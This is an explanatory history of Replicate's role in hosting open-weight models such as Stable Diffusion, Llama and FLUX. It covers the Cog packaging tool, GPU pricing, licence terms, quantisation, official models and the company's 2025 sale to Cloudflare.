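# Replicate's role in distributing Stable Diffusion, Llama, FLUX and other open-weight models

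## From research code to Stable Diffusion, 2019–2022

Replicate is an online platform where programmers run AI models other people have made. Two software engineers, Ben Firshman and Andreas Jansson, started it in 2019, and it has been part of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare since December 2025. It grew by hosting models that anyone can download: the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, then Meta's Llama language models, then Black Forest Labs' FLUX image models.

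Anyone who has such a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it on suitable hardware. Makers of open-weight models publish the weights, sometimes under a licence that restricts their use, while makers of proprietary models keep them private and offer access only through a service. Most of the weights Replicate serves are public, but its customers never handle them. They use hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to machines that Replicate controls and get back an image or some text. The requests go through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another and receive results.

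People pay Replicate to run models they could download for free, mostly because of how hard it was, around 2019, to get anyone else's model to work.

### Papers that did not run

Jansson had been a machine-learning engineer at Spotify, where his job included applying published research to the company's problems. Replicate's *Machine learning needs better tools* (2023), by Firshman, describes what that involved. A paper described the model in prose, there might be some code on GitHub, and with luck the weights were on somebody's Google Drive. Putting a model into production then took a researcher and an engineer several weeks, because they had to agree on an API, write a server and get CUDA working, Nvidia's software for computing on its graphics chips (GPUs).

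Firshman had worked at Docker, whose software packs a program into a container with everything it needs, so that it behaves the same on any computer. He thought containers had already solved problems like Jansson's for ordinary software.

The two of them took a while to act on this, and Firshman gave a fairly unflattering account of that period in a February 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *A Brief History of the Open Source AI Hacker*. They joined the Winter 2020 batch of Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, with a plan for a site that would run standard benchmarks on researchers' packaged models. Researchers liked the idea, but the founders could not see who would pay for it, and they finished the programme with no product and no customers. They then built tools for the Covid pandemic, which did not succeed, and a program for tracking experiments, which few researchers wanted. They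 returned to containers only after that. The public code repository for Cog, their packaging tool, dates from February 2021, according to Replicate's *Containers for machine learning* (2021). Jansson and Firshman's *Why Replicate is joining Cloudflare* gives a tidier account, in which Cog comes first and the platform second, and leaves out the other projects.

The first version of the site had no public API, but researchers could put a model on a web page with a form for visitors to try it. Firshman told Latent Space that researchers turned out to be poor users because they published something every six months and then forgot about it. Hobbyists came back far more often. In early 2021 they were combining CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, with an older kind of image generator, and copying and altering one another's code within days. One of their models, Pixray, appeared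 primarily on Replicate.

Pixray's creator then worked out the undocumented interface behind the web form and began using a script to generate images, which he was selling as NFTs. Instead of blocking him, Replicate sent him documentation and asked for roughly $1,000 a month. He agreed, becoming the first paying customer about two years after the company began. The founders had also wondered whether downloadable containers would be enough by themselves. According to Firshman, they were not, because getting a container to run on a GPU was still too hard for most software engineers.

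### From weights to an API

Turning a file of weights into a working API takes little work. Replicate's *Cog* (2022), the tool's documentation as of June that year, gives the example of a model that colours grayscale photographs. The model's developer writes two small files.

A file called cog.yaml specifies whether the model needs a GPU, which version of Python it uses, and which additional packages it needs, with their versions. A Python file, predict.py, contains two functions. The setup function loads the weights into memory when the container starts. The predict function runs for every request, passing one input through the model and returning the output. Loading several gigabytes is slow, so many requests use the same loaded copy.

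The maker then runs a single command, and Cog builds a container with compatible versions of CUDA and the other software the model needs. Cog also generates a web server from the declared inputs and outputs, which accepts requests in a fixed format. Anyone with a suitable machine can run the container at home. The maker can also send it to Replicate, which runs it on a rented GPU and gives it an address on the internet.

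A cog.yaml file for Stable Diffusion shows some of the setup this spares the user. It came with a code change titled *Add Replicate demo and API*, and it specifies CUDA 11.3, Python 3.8 and nineteen Python packages, each pinned to a version. A mismatch among these can be enough to stop a model from running. In Replicate's guide to Stable Diffusion, the customer writes only a few lines of code, which name the model, its version and a text prompt. Replicate calls each such request, with its result, a run or a prediction.

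The design has lasted. Replicate's *Cog* (2026) has the same two files and the same two functions, although predict is now called run.

### Renting a GPU by the second

A GPU costs money even when idle, and most applications use one in bursts, so Replicate shuts down models that are not in use. According to its *Billing* documentation, when a request arrives for an offline model, Replicate starts a copy on a GPU and fetches the weights before processing the queue. This startup delay is called a cold boot. The copy shuts down after a few minutes without requests. On public models, customers pay only for the seconds spent processing their requests, so Replicate covers the expense of the cold boot, although customers still have to wait for it. On most private models, customers also pay for setup and idle time.

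Customers of a public model share one pool of hardware. A popular model is probably already running when a request arrives, because someone else has just used it. An obscure model more often has to start up first.

In May 2023, Replicate was cheaper than renting a GPU all day for apps that made few images. *Run Replicate models on Brev* (Fong, 2023) listed an Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory at $8.28 an hour on Replicate, more than twice the $3.67 on Google Cloud. Fong was writing for Brev, which offered another way to run the same models, but *LangChain.Providers.Replicate*, the documentation of langchainex, an independent software library, gives the same Replicate price, $0.0023 a second. If an image takes five seconds, it costs 1.15 cents on Replicate, and an app that makes 200 images a day spends $2.30. Keeping the Google machine on all day costs $88.08. The two bills are equal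 at about 7,660 images a day, or roughly ten and a half hours of computing. Above that, an engineer who is able to run the model directly should probably do so.

The sum leaves out the engineer's time, which for a small team may matter more than the GPU. Prices have also fallen considerably. In August 2026, Replicate's *stability-ai/stable-diffusion* page listed a run at about $0.0026, for roughly two seconds on a larger A100. Replicate's *Pricing* page shows that the company now charges for some other models by input and output instead of time.

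Replicate owned almost none of this hardware. Firshman told Latent Space that it rented mainly from Google Cloud and CoreWeave, a specialist in GPU computing. Cloud companies preferred customers who would commit to many GPUs for a long time, which small start-ups could not do. Replicate pooled the demand of thousands of users, made the long commitments itself and resold the time in increments as short as a tenth of a second. One of the interviewers compared this to a bank turning short-term deposits into long-term loans, and Firshman accepted the comparison. Replicate also took on the risk that demand would drop while its commitments remained.

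### August 2022

Until the summer of 2022, few people used these tools. The best-known image generator, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was proprietary and in private beta, and most programmers could not build on it.

Stable Diffusion produces an image from a written description. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, with computing power from the London start-up Stability AI and help from the volunteer research groups EleutherAI and LAION. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which covered an initial release to researchers, reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. The public release followed on 22 August. It included the weights, the code, a description of the model's limits and an image filter that anyone running the software could adjust to block unwanted images.

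Stable Diffusion could run on a good gaming computer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave the memory requirement as 6.9 gigabytes on the graphics card, preferably one from Nvidia. Training the model had taken 150,000 hours of A100 time, according to the model card, which Replicate reproduces on its page for the model, but people who downloaded it did not have to repeat that training.

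Many people ran the model at home, but a website or phone app needs a GPU that is available at any hour, and Replicate moved quickly to offer this. It created the repository for its package at 21:39 UTC on the day of the release, according to the record for Replicate's *Stable Diffusion v2 Cog model* (2022). That does not prove the service was live that evening, but it was certainly running within a week, since the programmer Simon Willison, who had no part in either company, pointed his readers to it on 29 August. Willison's *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) describes a feature that turns a rough sketch into a finished picture. People could already try it in a browser on Replicate or on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while Stability AI's own product, DreamStudio, was apparently due to get it the following week. Because the weights were public, other companies could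 release a feature before Stability AI did. Willison also linked to Firshman's instructions for running the model on an Apple laptop without Replicate.

Outside contributors extended Replicate's presence in the code that people were copying by adding a Replicate demo and API to a fork of the model's public repository, a copy that other people develop separately. The record of the change does not show a merge into the original repository, which belonged to the research group CompVis. A merge would have been a stronger sign that the model's makers approved.

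The traffic arrived immediately. Menon's *Painting the Town AI* describes Firshman at home in San Francisco, about to test positive for Covid, watching a spike in visitors and fearing that it would bring the site down. He, Jansson and their two employees concluded that patches would not be enough. "We needed to rewrite our entire infrastructure," Firshman told Menon. A customer's app was about to appear on Japanese national television, so they made the broadcast their deadline and finished the rewrite in a couple of weeks.

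In their December 2025 post, Jansson and Firshman remember it differently, saying they had "mature infrastructure" that could handle the interest when Stable Diffusion came out.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Menon wrote her profile for the venture capital firm Sequoia, and Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Replicate* confirms that the firm led Replicate's seed round and invested again in the next one. An investor has reason to like a story about four people and an impossible deadline. The founders were announcing that they had joined Cloudflare, so they had reason to make Replicate sound solid. Firshman is also the main witness for both versions, so neither independently confirms the other. The profile is still more believable on this point, because it quotes him saying that the system "wasn't up to par", an unlikely thing to invent, and gives details where the later post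 has only the word "mature". That word may fit the design, since Cog, the API and the billing all existed by then, but the capacity behind them evidently did not.

Much of what customers built was simple. Menon mentions an app that redecorated a photograph of the user's room in a chosen style, and another that sharpened old, blurred pictures. Others made avatars from a handful of selfies, using fine-tunes, which are versions of a model trained further on a small set of new data. Firshman told Latent Space that people published variants for animation and repeating game textures within the first week. DALL-E 2 produced comparable images, but nobody outside OpenAI could modify it this way. Replicate benefited from Stable Diffusion's openness because tinkerers uploaded their variants and app developers paid to run them.

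The size of the surge is hard to measure because the available run counts come from years later. The main Stable Diffusion page on Replicate, which covers versions 1.4 to 2.1, showed 110.2 million runs in March 2025 and 111.1 million in August 2026, so nearly all of the runs took place before March 2025. A separate copy under an app company's name, *zedge/stable-diffusion*, had reached 53.1 million runs by June 2026, almost half the main page's total. Orrick's *Open-Source AI* (2023), a notice from Replicate's law firm, reported two million sign-ups by software developers in the year and a half to December 2023, and 30,000 paying customers, fewer than one for every sixty sign-ups. Firshman later clarified that many of the two million users were developers, but not all.

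### What the licence asked of a host

Replicate could host Stable Diffusion without asking permission or paying its makers a fee or a share of revenue. The model's purpose-written licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), grants everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute it. The licence counts API access as distribution and expressly permits hosting for third parties, including by commercial hosts. It claims no rights in the images that users make.

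Stable Diffusion's licence requires a host to give recipients a copy of the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark any files it has changed. More importantly, the host must include the licence's use restrictions in its own agreement with users as an enforceable provision, and must require users to comply. The restrictions forbid using the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, spread verifiable falsehoods in order to hurt people, or defame or harass others. They also forbid using it to give medical advice, discriminate, make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, or predict that a person will commit a crime. The same restrictions apply to every fine-tune, whatever other terms its author chooses.

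The makers thus left part of the enforcement to the services that hosted the model for the public. People who download the weights are also bound by the licence, but their use is unobserved. A host has accounts, payment details and a saved record of each run, so it can at least act on a breach, though how far hosts do so is part of the later dispute over misuse. Replicate's Stable Diffusion page linked to the licence in March 2025, which gave users notice of its terms, but the enforceable provision would have to be in the company's terms of service.

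Replicate did not need a contract with the model's makers, and it is unclear whether it had one in 2022. Stability AI thanked Hugging Face and CoreWeave in its release post but did not mention Replicate. Replicate listed the model under the name "stability-ai", as though Stability AI had published it there, but the code behind the listing was in Replicate's own repository. The licence gives no permission to use the makers' trademarks or suggest their endorsement, so the companies probably had at least an informal understanding. By February 2024 they had some kind of working relationship, as Firshman told Latent Space that "we work with Meta and Stability" to maintain their models. Stability AI did not object to this kind of arrangement in general. In a statement to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Stability AI (2023) described hosted applications as the ordinary way for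 users to reach an open model once developers had adapted it.

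## Hosting Meta's Llama models, 2023–2024

Meta announced a family of language models in *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023). The models came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Programmers wanted to use them as freely as Stable Diffusion, but the licence allowed only noncommercial research. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case.

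Meta kept control of the weights for about a week. Then, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the whole package, and others put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. Meta filed takedown requests.

### Homer Simpson and the research licence

In March 2023 Replicate fine-tuned LLaMA to write dialogue for *The Simpsons*. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, describes the data as about 60,000 lines from the scripts of the first twelve seasons. Each training example gave the preceding dialogue, the name of the next character to speak, and that character's line. After 90 minutes of training, the model could continue a scene in the voice of whichever character came next. Simon Willison had assumed that so little text would hardly affect a model already trained on so much. Even the smallest LLaMA had been trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of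 words). Willison (2023), in *Fine-tune LLaMA to speak like Homer Simpson*, admitted that he had been wrong, basing this on how the generated dialogue read.

Anyone could copy the method, but sharing a complete fine-tune was harder because it is an altered copy of the original weights, which Meta gave only to approved applicants. Stanford's Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, had the same problem, and its weights were not public. Replicate published a guide to rebuilding it, which Plushcap's *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* summarises. Readers had to supply their own LLaMA weights and combine them with the training data and a script.

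Replicate also hosted LLaMA itself. The page for the 7-billion-parameter model, replicate/llama-7b, carried a note that it was for research and not for commercial use. Customers in a trial programme could fine-tune the model without holding a copy, by supplying a file of prompts and desired replies. It is unclear whether Meta agreed to let Replicate, which sells computing time, offer a noncommercial model this way. The page was still up in July 2026 and showed 99,500 runs.

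### 18 July 2023

Meta (2023), in *Meta and Microsoft Introduce the Next Generation of Llama*, made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. Willison had an unofficial copy on his laptop by the afternoon of the release, but people who wanted the weights from Meta had to fill in a form and wait for approval, while those who used the models on Replicate needed only an account.

The version that Willison used on Replicate that day was the 13-billion-parameter chat model, which the infrastructure team at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had published there that morning. Matt Bornstein, a partner at the firm, said on a launch-day podcast, Latent Space's *Llama 2*, that the team wanted people to be able to try the model with an API call and build it into their apps. The team also released a demonstration chatbot that ran on Replicate. Replicate's *What happened with Llama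 2 in the last 24 hours?* lists it as "powered by Streamlit, Replicate, and Fly.io". The chatbot's notes, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, include thanks to Replicate's team and a link to a template for putting Llama 2 on the platform.

Willison had a plugin working the same day. His program LLM sends prompts to language models from the command line, and *Accessing Llama 2 from the command-line with the llm-replicate plugin* (Willison, 2023) explains how to connect it to a16z's model. The user installs the plugin, pastes in a Replicate key and registers the model's name. Willison asked for ten names for a pet pelican, then five more with a nautical theme, and each reply took between seven and eight seconds. By the time of the podcast he had run up 26 cents in charges, which Bornstein offered to refund.

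Within a day, Replicate had chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and customers could fine-tune the smallest. A later Replicate guide, *Run Llama 2 with an API*, recommends the 70-billion-parameter chat model for accuracy and the smaller ones for speed. It also suggests a 70-billion-parameter base model, which lacks the chat training, for tasks such as continuing a user's own writing. Menon reports that Llama 2 brought Replicate its biggest week of growth up to then, but gives no figure.

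### Meta's terms

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is stricter on hosts than the Stable Diffusion licence. Meta can end the agreement if a licensee breaches it, and the licensee must then delete the model, whereas the Stable Diffusion licence is irrevocable. The licensee must also indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from its use or distribution of the model.

Anyone who makes the model available to others has to give them a copy of the agreement. Unlike the Stable Diffusion licence, Meta's does not mention API access, so it is arguable how far this duty applies when customers receive only the output. The acceptable use policy is clearer. Licensees promise not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for purposes that include fraud, malware, weapons development, military work and passing off its output as human, so a host that knowingly served a customer with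 one of these purposes would itself be in breach. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that Meta cannot see the inputs or outputs of a model that someone else is running, so it cannot monitor for such breaches.

Two other limits drew attention at the launch. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) thought this was at odds with the altruistic tone of the announcement. The clause counted users only in the month before the release, so it applied to a few very large companies but not to start-ups that might grow that large later. Licensees also could not use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. Meta relaxed that rule with Llama 3.1 in 2024, allowing developers to train other models on the output if they credit Llama and begin the new model's name with "Llama".

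### What fits on a GPU

Language models are usually much bigger than Stable Diffusion, which was small enough to run on a gaming computer. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so every billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes (GB). The larger version of Nvidia's A100, a standard data-centre GPU in 2023, has 80 GB of memory.

| Parameters | Weights at two bytes each | 80 GB GPUs needed | Weights at one byte each | 80 GB GPUs needed |
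|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 | 7 GB | 1 |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 1 | 13 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | 70 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 | 405 GB | 6 |

These minimums cover only the weights. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the amount rises with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. GPU servers commonly hold eight GPUs with a total of 640 GB of memory, so the largest Llama 3.1 model does not fit on one server at two bytes per parameter. Whoever hosts the model has to split it between machines and keep them synchronized.

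Someone with a good laptop and some patience could run the smaller Llama models without a host. *Llama2 Demo Apps*, a set of examples from Meta's llama-recipes code collection, tested the 13-billion-parameter chat model around autumn 2023. A compressed copy answered in about 20 seconds on an Apple laptop and could take more than 20 minutes on the free GPU in Google's Colab service. Replicate typically finished within 10 seconds, for less than a cent. Doing without a host was much harder with the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a well-funded start-up might hesitate to keep eleven GPUs running for its own use of the 405-billion-parameter model.

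Replicate's hosting does not help organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company, because a prompt sent to Replicate leaves the organisation just as one sent to OpenAI does. These organisations have to find their own GPUs. Latent Space called their needs perhaps the biggest reason for wanting open models.

### The model behind the name

Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's weights so that each takes less space. In an 8-bit version, each weight takes one byte and has 256 possible values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. This halves the memory the model needs and often makes it faster, but can change its answers a little. On a16z's demonstration chatbot, the 70-billion-parameter model ran on a single 80 GB A100. The weights would have needed 140 GB at two bytes each, so the copy was almost certainly quantised.

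In March 2025, Replicate's *meta/llama-2-7b* page described the model as the base version of Llama 2 7B, but the heading above the sample code called it "replicate-internal/llama-2-7b-int8-1xa100-80gb-triton". That name indicates that the model used 8-bit integers and ran on one 80 GB A100 GPU. "Triton" is probably Nvidia's software for serving models. The sample code itself used only the name "meta/llama-2-7b". The full 14 GB model would have fitted easily on that GPU, so Replicate probably used the 8-bit version to run faster or serve more people at once. Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but the page gives no measurements for this model.

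Hosts can also limit a model's context window, the number of tokens it can take into account at once, counting the prompt and the reply. Replicate's *Run Meta Llama 3.1 405B with an API*, posted on 23 July 2024, gave a window of 8,000 tokens, or around 6,000 English words. Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of 128,000. The lower figure may have been a real limit, since long contexts use a lot of memory, or it may have been left over from an older post. Plushcap's *Run Meta Llama 3 with an API* shows that Replicate had given the same figure for Llama 3, which was double Llama 2's window.

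A host's input limits and settings can mislead anyone who evaluates a model through it. Suppose a researcher sends the 405-billion-parameter model a 50,000-token contract and asks about a clause near the end. If the service accepts only 8,000 tokens, the test fails without showing how well Meta's weights handle long documents. The sample code for llama-2-7b capped replies at 500 tokens and set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.95. Another host might use different values.

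An evaluator should therefore record the host, the exact version, the settings and the date, and should treat the result as a finding about that service. With an open-weight model, anyone who doubts the result can run the original and compare, which outsiders cannot do with a proprietary model. But the comparison is most expensive for the 405-billion-parameter model, which people are least likely to be able to run themselves.

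### Paying by the token

At first Replicate charged for Llama 2 by the second, as it did for images. *Llama2 Demo Apps* lists a price of $0.000725 a second for the 13-billion-parameter chat model, so a ten-second reply cost about 0.7 cents. By March 2025 Replicate was pricing llama-2-7b by the token, with separate rates for input and output. Output generally costs more because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to produce its reply one token at a time.

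In July 2026, LLM Reference, a third-party directory, listed Llama 2 70B Chat on Replicate at $0.65 per million input tokens and $2.75 per million output tokens (*Using Llama 2 70B Chat on Replicate API*). It listed the same prices for Llama 3 70B in September (*Using Llama 3 70B on Replicate API*), and $0.05 and $0.25 for the much smaller Llama 3 8B (*Using Llama 3 8B on Replicate API*). At those rates, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token reply costs about 0.2 cents on either 70B model and less than 0.02 cents on the 8B model.

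A customer could instead have rented four 40 GB A100s to run a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. At Google's May 2023 price of $3.67 an hour each, the GPUs would cost $352 a day, as much as about 174,000 of those requests. That break-even point is far higher than Stable Diffusion's. This estimate combines prices from different years, and GPU rents have fallen, so the break-even point in 2026 is probably lower, though few small apps would come close to it.

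Token pricing also shifts the cost of slow replies from customers, who used to pay by the second, to Replicate. Because the price per token is fixed, Replicate keeps the savings if it finds a faster way to run the model, which gives it a reason to quantise.

### Replicate's standing with Meta

Meta did not name Replicate as a launch partner for Llama 2. Its announcement called Microsoft the preferred partner and said the model was available on Azure, Amazon Web Services, Hugging Face "and other providers". A Hugging Face researcher told Latent Space that the company had some details in advance. The signatories of the *Statement of Support for Meta's Open Approach to Today's AI* (Meta, 2023) included seven people from Andreessen Horowitz and executives of the rival hosts Hugging Face and Together AI, but nobody from Replicate.

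The relationship was friendlier in Meta's documentation. Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (September 2023) listed Replicate among the start-ups "using or evaluating Llama 2", although on the same day Meta named Amazon its first managed API partner. Meta's example apps used Replicate whenever they needed Llama 2 in the cloud, and directed readers to open an account there. A later developer guide from Meta, *Meta Llama in the Cloud*, has sections on the big cloud companies and lists Replicate under "Other hosting providers", alongside Together AI, Groq and Cloudflare, which later bought Replicate. Firshman's remark in February 2024 that Replicate worked with Meta fits this record, as long as it isn't taken to mean a formal partnership.

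Llama was still on Replicate in 2026. The Llama 2 guide was online in June, and LLM Reference still listed two Llama 3 models there in September, though a listing does not prove that the models could still be run. Meta's focus had shifted by August, when its developer site listed a newer family called Muse ahead of Llama. That month, the site's FAQ named a dozen companies that host Llama, "and many others", but not Replicate.

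## FLUX, official models and the sale to Cloudflare, 2024–2026

Black Forest Labs welcomed Replicate more clearly than Meta had. The company was founded by researchers who had created Stable Diffusion, and it released its first image models, the FLUX.1 family, on 1 August 2024. In the announcement, Black Forest Labs (2024) said the models were available on Replicate and on fal.ai, a rival host. In an early version of its code repository, the company also linked to a third host, Mystic, and called all three its partners. Andreessen Horowitz, whose engineers had put Llama 2 on Replicate a year earlier, led Black Forest Labs' $31 million seed round.

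### Three versions of FLUX.1

Black Forest Labs kept the weights of the best version, FLUX.1 [pro], private. Anyone could download [dev], but only for noncommercial use. The company released the third version, [schnell] (German for "fast"), under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use.

Black Forest Labs trained the two downloadable versions, [dev] and [schnell], to reproduce the results of a slower computation. An image model of this kind starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step it normally runs twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. [dev] produces the combined result in a single pass, which roughly halves the computation. [schnell] also takes bigger steps, so it needs only about four, while Replicate recommends 28 to 50 for [dev]. Replicate's *FLUX.1*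 lists launch prices of 5.5 cents an image for [pro], 3 cents for [dev] and 0.3 cents for [schnell]. The tenfold price difference between [dev] and [schnell] is roughly in line with the difference in steps.

All three have 12 billion parameters, so the weights take up 24 GB at two bytes each, far more than the 6.9 GB that Stable Diffusion needed. Few gaming computers had that much graphics memory, which made hosting more useful. Replicate's "go_fast" setting ran a version rounded to 8 bits by default. Replicate documented the rounding and let customers turn it off.

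Replicate's launch post introduced FLUX.1 as "a new open-source image generation model", a description that fits only [schnell]. Open-source licences permit commercial use, which [dev]'s did not, and nobody outside Black Forest Labs could download [pro] without an agreement. The label blurred a distinction on which Black Forest Labs was building its business, but it was probably loose rather than deceptive, since the same post correctly described the terms of [dev] and [schnell] further down.

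### Commercial rights for [dev]

Replicate's *black-forest-labs/flux-dev* allows customers to use images commercially if they generate them on Replicate with FLUX.1 models or fine-tunes of those models, but not if they download the weights and generate the images on their own computers.

The FLUX.1 [dev] licence, as ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces it, limits noncommercial use to cases where the user receives no direct or indirect payment from the model "or its output". Yet the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, lists commercial purposes among the permitted uses of images, without requiring that the images come from a host. Replicate repeats that line on the same page as its own stricter rule. It is therefore unclear whether a designer who makes a poster with the model at home may sell it.

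In the Hugging Face thread *Commercial usage enquiry*, PannyDostmaa asked how to get a licence for a paid photo service. One participant reported an emailed reply from Black Forest Labs, which said that a customer needed a separate agreement unless they both trained the fine-tune and generated the images on Replicate. For a separate agreement, the company would ask about volumes and then quote a price. The thread is weak evidence for the exact terms because it doesn't include a copy of the email, and the condition about training goes beyond what Replicate told its customers.

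Black Forest Labs also sells commercial rights directly. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* allow a business to run [dev] models on its own machines as part of an application. According to the company's *Overview & Pricing*, the business can also fine-tune the models and offer the fine-tuned versions to its users.

Replicate was selling a commercial licence to FLUX.1 [dev] along with the computing. Commercial rights to Stable Diffusion came free with the download, so customers paid a host for convenience. With FLUX.1 [dev], a small business could pay Replicate a few cents an image instead of negotiating with Black Forest Labs. This arrangement presumably rests on a contract between the two companies, but neither has published one, and it is unclear how much of each payment goes to Black Forest Labs.

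### Fine-tuning FLUX

Replicate added fine-tuning for FLUX.1 [dev] later in 2024. According to its guide, customers provide a file of example images and a trigger word, an invented string such as "CYBRPNK" that stands for the new style, person or object in prompts.

The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Suppose one part of the model is a grid of weights, W, with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust all 16 million numbers. LoRA uses W + BA instead, where B has 4,000 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W, but the training has only 128,000 numbers to learn, 0.8% as many. (The 16 is a choice, and a larger number allows a more detailed correction.)

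A typical FLUX training run used about 20 images, took 20 minutes on an Nvidia H100 GPU and cost around $1.85. Replicate advertised a price under $2 for runs of 20 to 30 minutes, although at its own rate a 30-minute run would cost $2.75. Replicate made FLUX training faster and cheaper in May 2025.

The corrections' small size probably also explains why Replicate does not charge for idle time on private FLUX fine-tunes, although it does on most private models. A host can keep one copy of [dev] loaded and apply whichever correction a request needs, so it does not have to reserve a GPU for each customer. Customers could also have the finished fine-tune sent to Hugging Face, but under Replicate's rule they could not sell images they made with it on their own computers.

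By contrast, Replicate announced in December 2024 that it had stopped supporting language-model training, which it had introduced the week Llama 2 was released. The notice appears in its changelog below *The little things, week ending January 31, 2025* (2025).

### Official models

On 3 October 2024 Black Forest Labs released FLUX1.1 [pro], which it said was six times as fast as its predecessor, and launched its own API. Simon Willison tried the model on Replicate the same day. Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, thought Black Forest Labs had found a potentially workable business in giving away its smallest model, letting people download the next for noncommercial use, and selling access to the best through its API and partners. Replicate could offer [schnell] without anyone's permission, but it depended on Black Forest Labs for the [pro] models and now competed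 with it for customers.

Replicate launched its official-models programme on 29 January 2025. Until then, its catalogue had consisted largely of community models, which users publish. In its documentation, Replicate promises to keep official models running at all times, so that customers do not wait through cold boots, and not to change inputs and outputs in ways that would break customers' code. It works with the models' authors to maintain them. Customers pay for the output (per image, second of video or token) instead of the running time. Replicate already charged per image for FLUX.1 when that model launched, so the programme extended an existing way of charging.

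Customers can call an official model by name, without specifying a version, and Replicate keeps it up to date. Because the interface is stable, apps keep working after an update, but a researcher who repeats an experiment a few months later may unknowingly be testing a different model.

Two listings of [dev] show how billing by the image compares with billing by running time. The official model costs 2.5 cents an image, down from 3 cents at launch. *lucataco/flux-dev*, a copy that a user published, costs about 5.3 cents a run, for 55 seconds on an Nvidia L40S GPU. If each run makes one image, the copy would have to finish in under 26 seconds to be cheaper. Much of the price difference is probably due to Replicate tuning the official version for speed, while the copy uses a general-purpose software library.

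Billing by output also makes costs easier to predict. On the official model, a customer pays the same price for any number of steps up to 50. On the copy, an image with 50 steps would take nearly 80% longer than one with 28 and cost proportionally more. Replicate absorbs the variation in computing cost on official models, much as it does when it sells text by the token.

Replicate shuts down idle community models to save money, but it cannot do this with the official models it hosts itself, so it also pays for their GPUs when they are idle. Replicate charges customers $5.49 an hour for an H100, and at that rate an idle hour costs as much as 220 [dev] images bring in. Replicate's own costs are presumably lower, but it has to recover them through the price per image, so the customers who use a model heavily pay most of the cost of keeping it ready.

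### Ten proprietary models out of twelve

Replicate's documentation names twelve of its more than 100 official models. Ten are proprietary: ByteDance's Seedance 1 Pro and Lite, Kuaishou's Kling 2.1, Google's Veo 3 and Imagen 4 Ultra, Black Forest Labs' FLUX Kontext Pro and Max, Ideogram v3 Turbo, MiniMax's Video-01 and Recraft V3. The other two are Meta's Llama 3 70B, which is open-weight, and Replicate's tool for fine-tuning an open-weight FLUX model.

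The "official" label therefore does not indicate whether a model is open. Replicate, which had begun by making published research easier to run, was now advertising models whose makers published no weights. Because Replicate picked the examples, the list is a poor guide to the proportion of open and closed models. On its pricing page in November 2026, five of the eight models priced by output were open-weight: FLUX.1 [dev] and [schnell], the language model DeepSeek R1, and two versions of the video model Wan 2.1.

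For at least some proprietary models, Replicate passes requests to the maker instead of running the model itself. According to Replicate (2026), customers using Google's image model Nano Banana Pro can have another model take over when Google's API is at capacity. Cloudflare's *Prediction issue on OpenAI models via Replicate* (2026), a notice from 10 November, describes requests failing with a "token_invalidated" error. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's servers had stopped accepting Replicate's credentials. The title of Pingoru's *Downstream errors for Black Forest Labs models* (2026) may point to the same arrangement for FLUX. This record from a monitoring service covers a fault that lasted more than nine hours in March, but it does not name the models affected.

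Replicate's GPUs and its packaging tool, Cog, add little to a request of this kind. Customers benefit from having one account, one bill and one way of writing requests for models from many companies, but they are exposed to faults at both Replicate and the model's maker. They also can't download the weights and carry on elsewhere if the maker withdraws the model.

### The sale

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network that speeds up and protects websites. It also sells computing services to programmers, including Workers AI, a service for running AI models. On 17 November 2025, it announced in a press release that it had agreed to buy Replicate and expected to complete the purchase within two months (Cloudflare, 2025). Jansson and Firshman announced on 1 December that Replicate was already part of Cloudflare. The Stack noted that Cloudflare had not disclosed the terms.

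The announcement emphasized Replicate's catalogue of more than 50,000 models. The press release called them "production-ready", but in a blog post that day Cloudflare (2025) described them as open-source and fine-tuned. A customer could fine-tune FLUX in 20 minutes for about $2, so the total is a poor guide to how many distinct models a business could depend on.

Cloudflare planned to add Replicate's whole catalogue to Workers AI. It also wanted Replicate's experience with fine-tuning and Cog, so its customers could bring their own models. It promised that existing Replicate customers' code would keep working.

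Jansson and Firshman attributed the sale to a change in what their customers were building. In 2022, many apps were a single model behind an attractive interface. By 2025, the model was often one part of a larger system that also needed services Cloudflare sold, such as databases and file storage.

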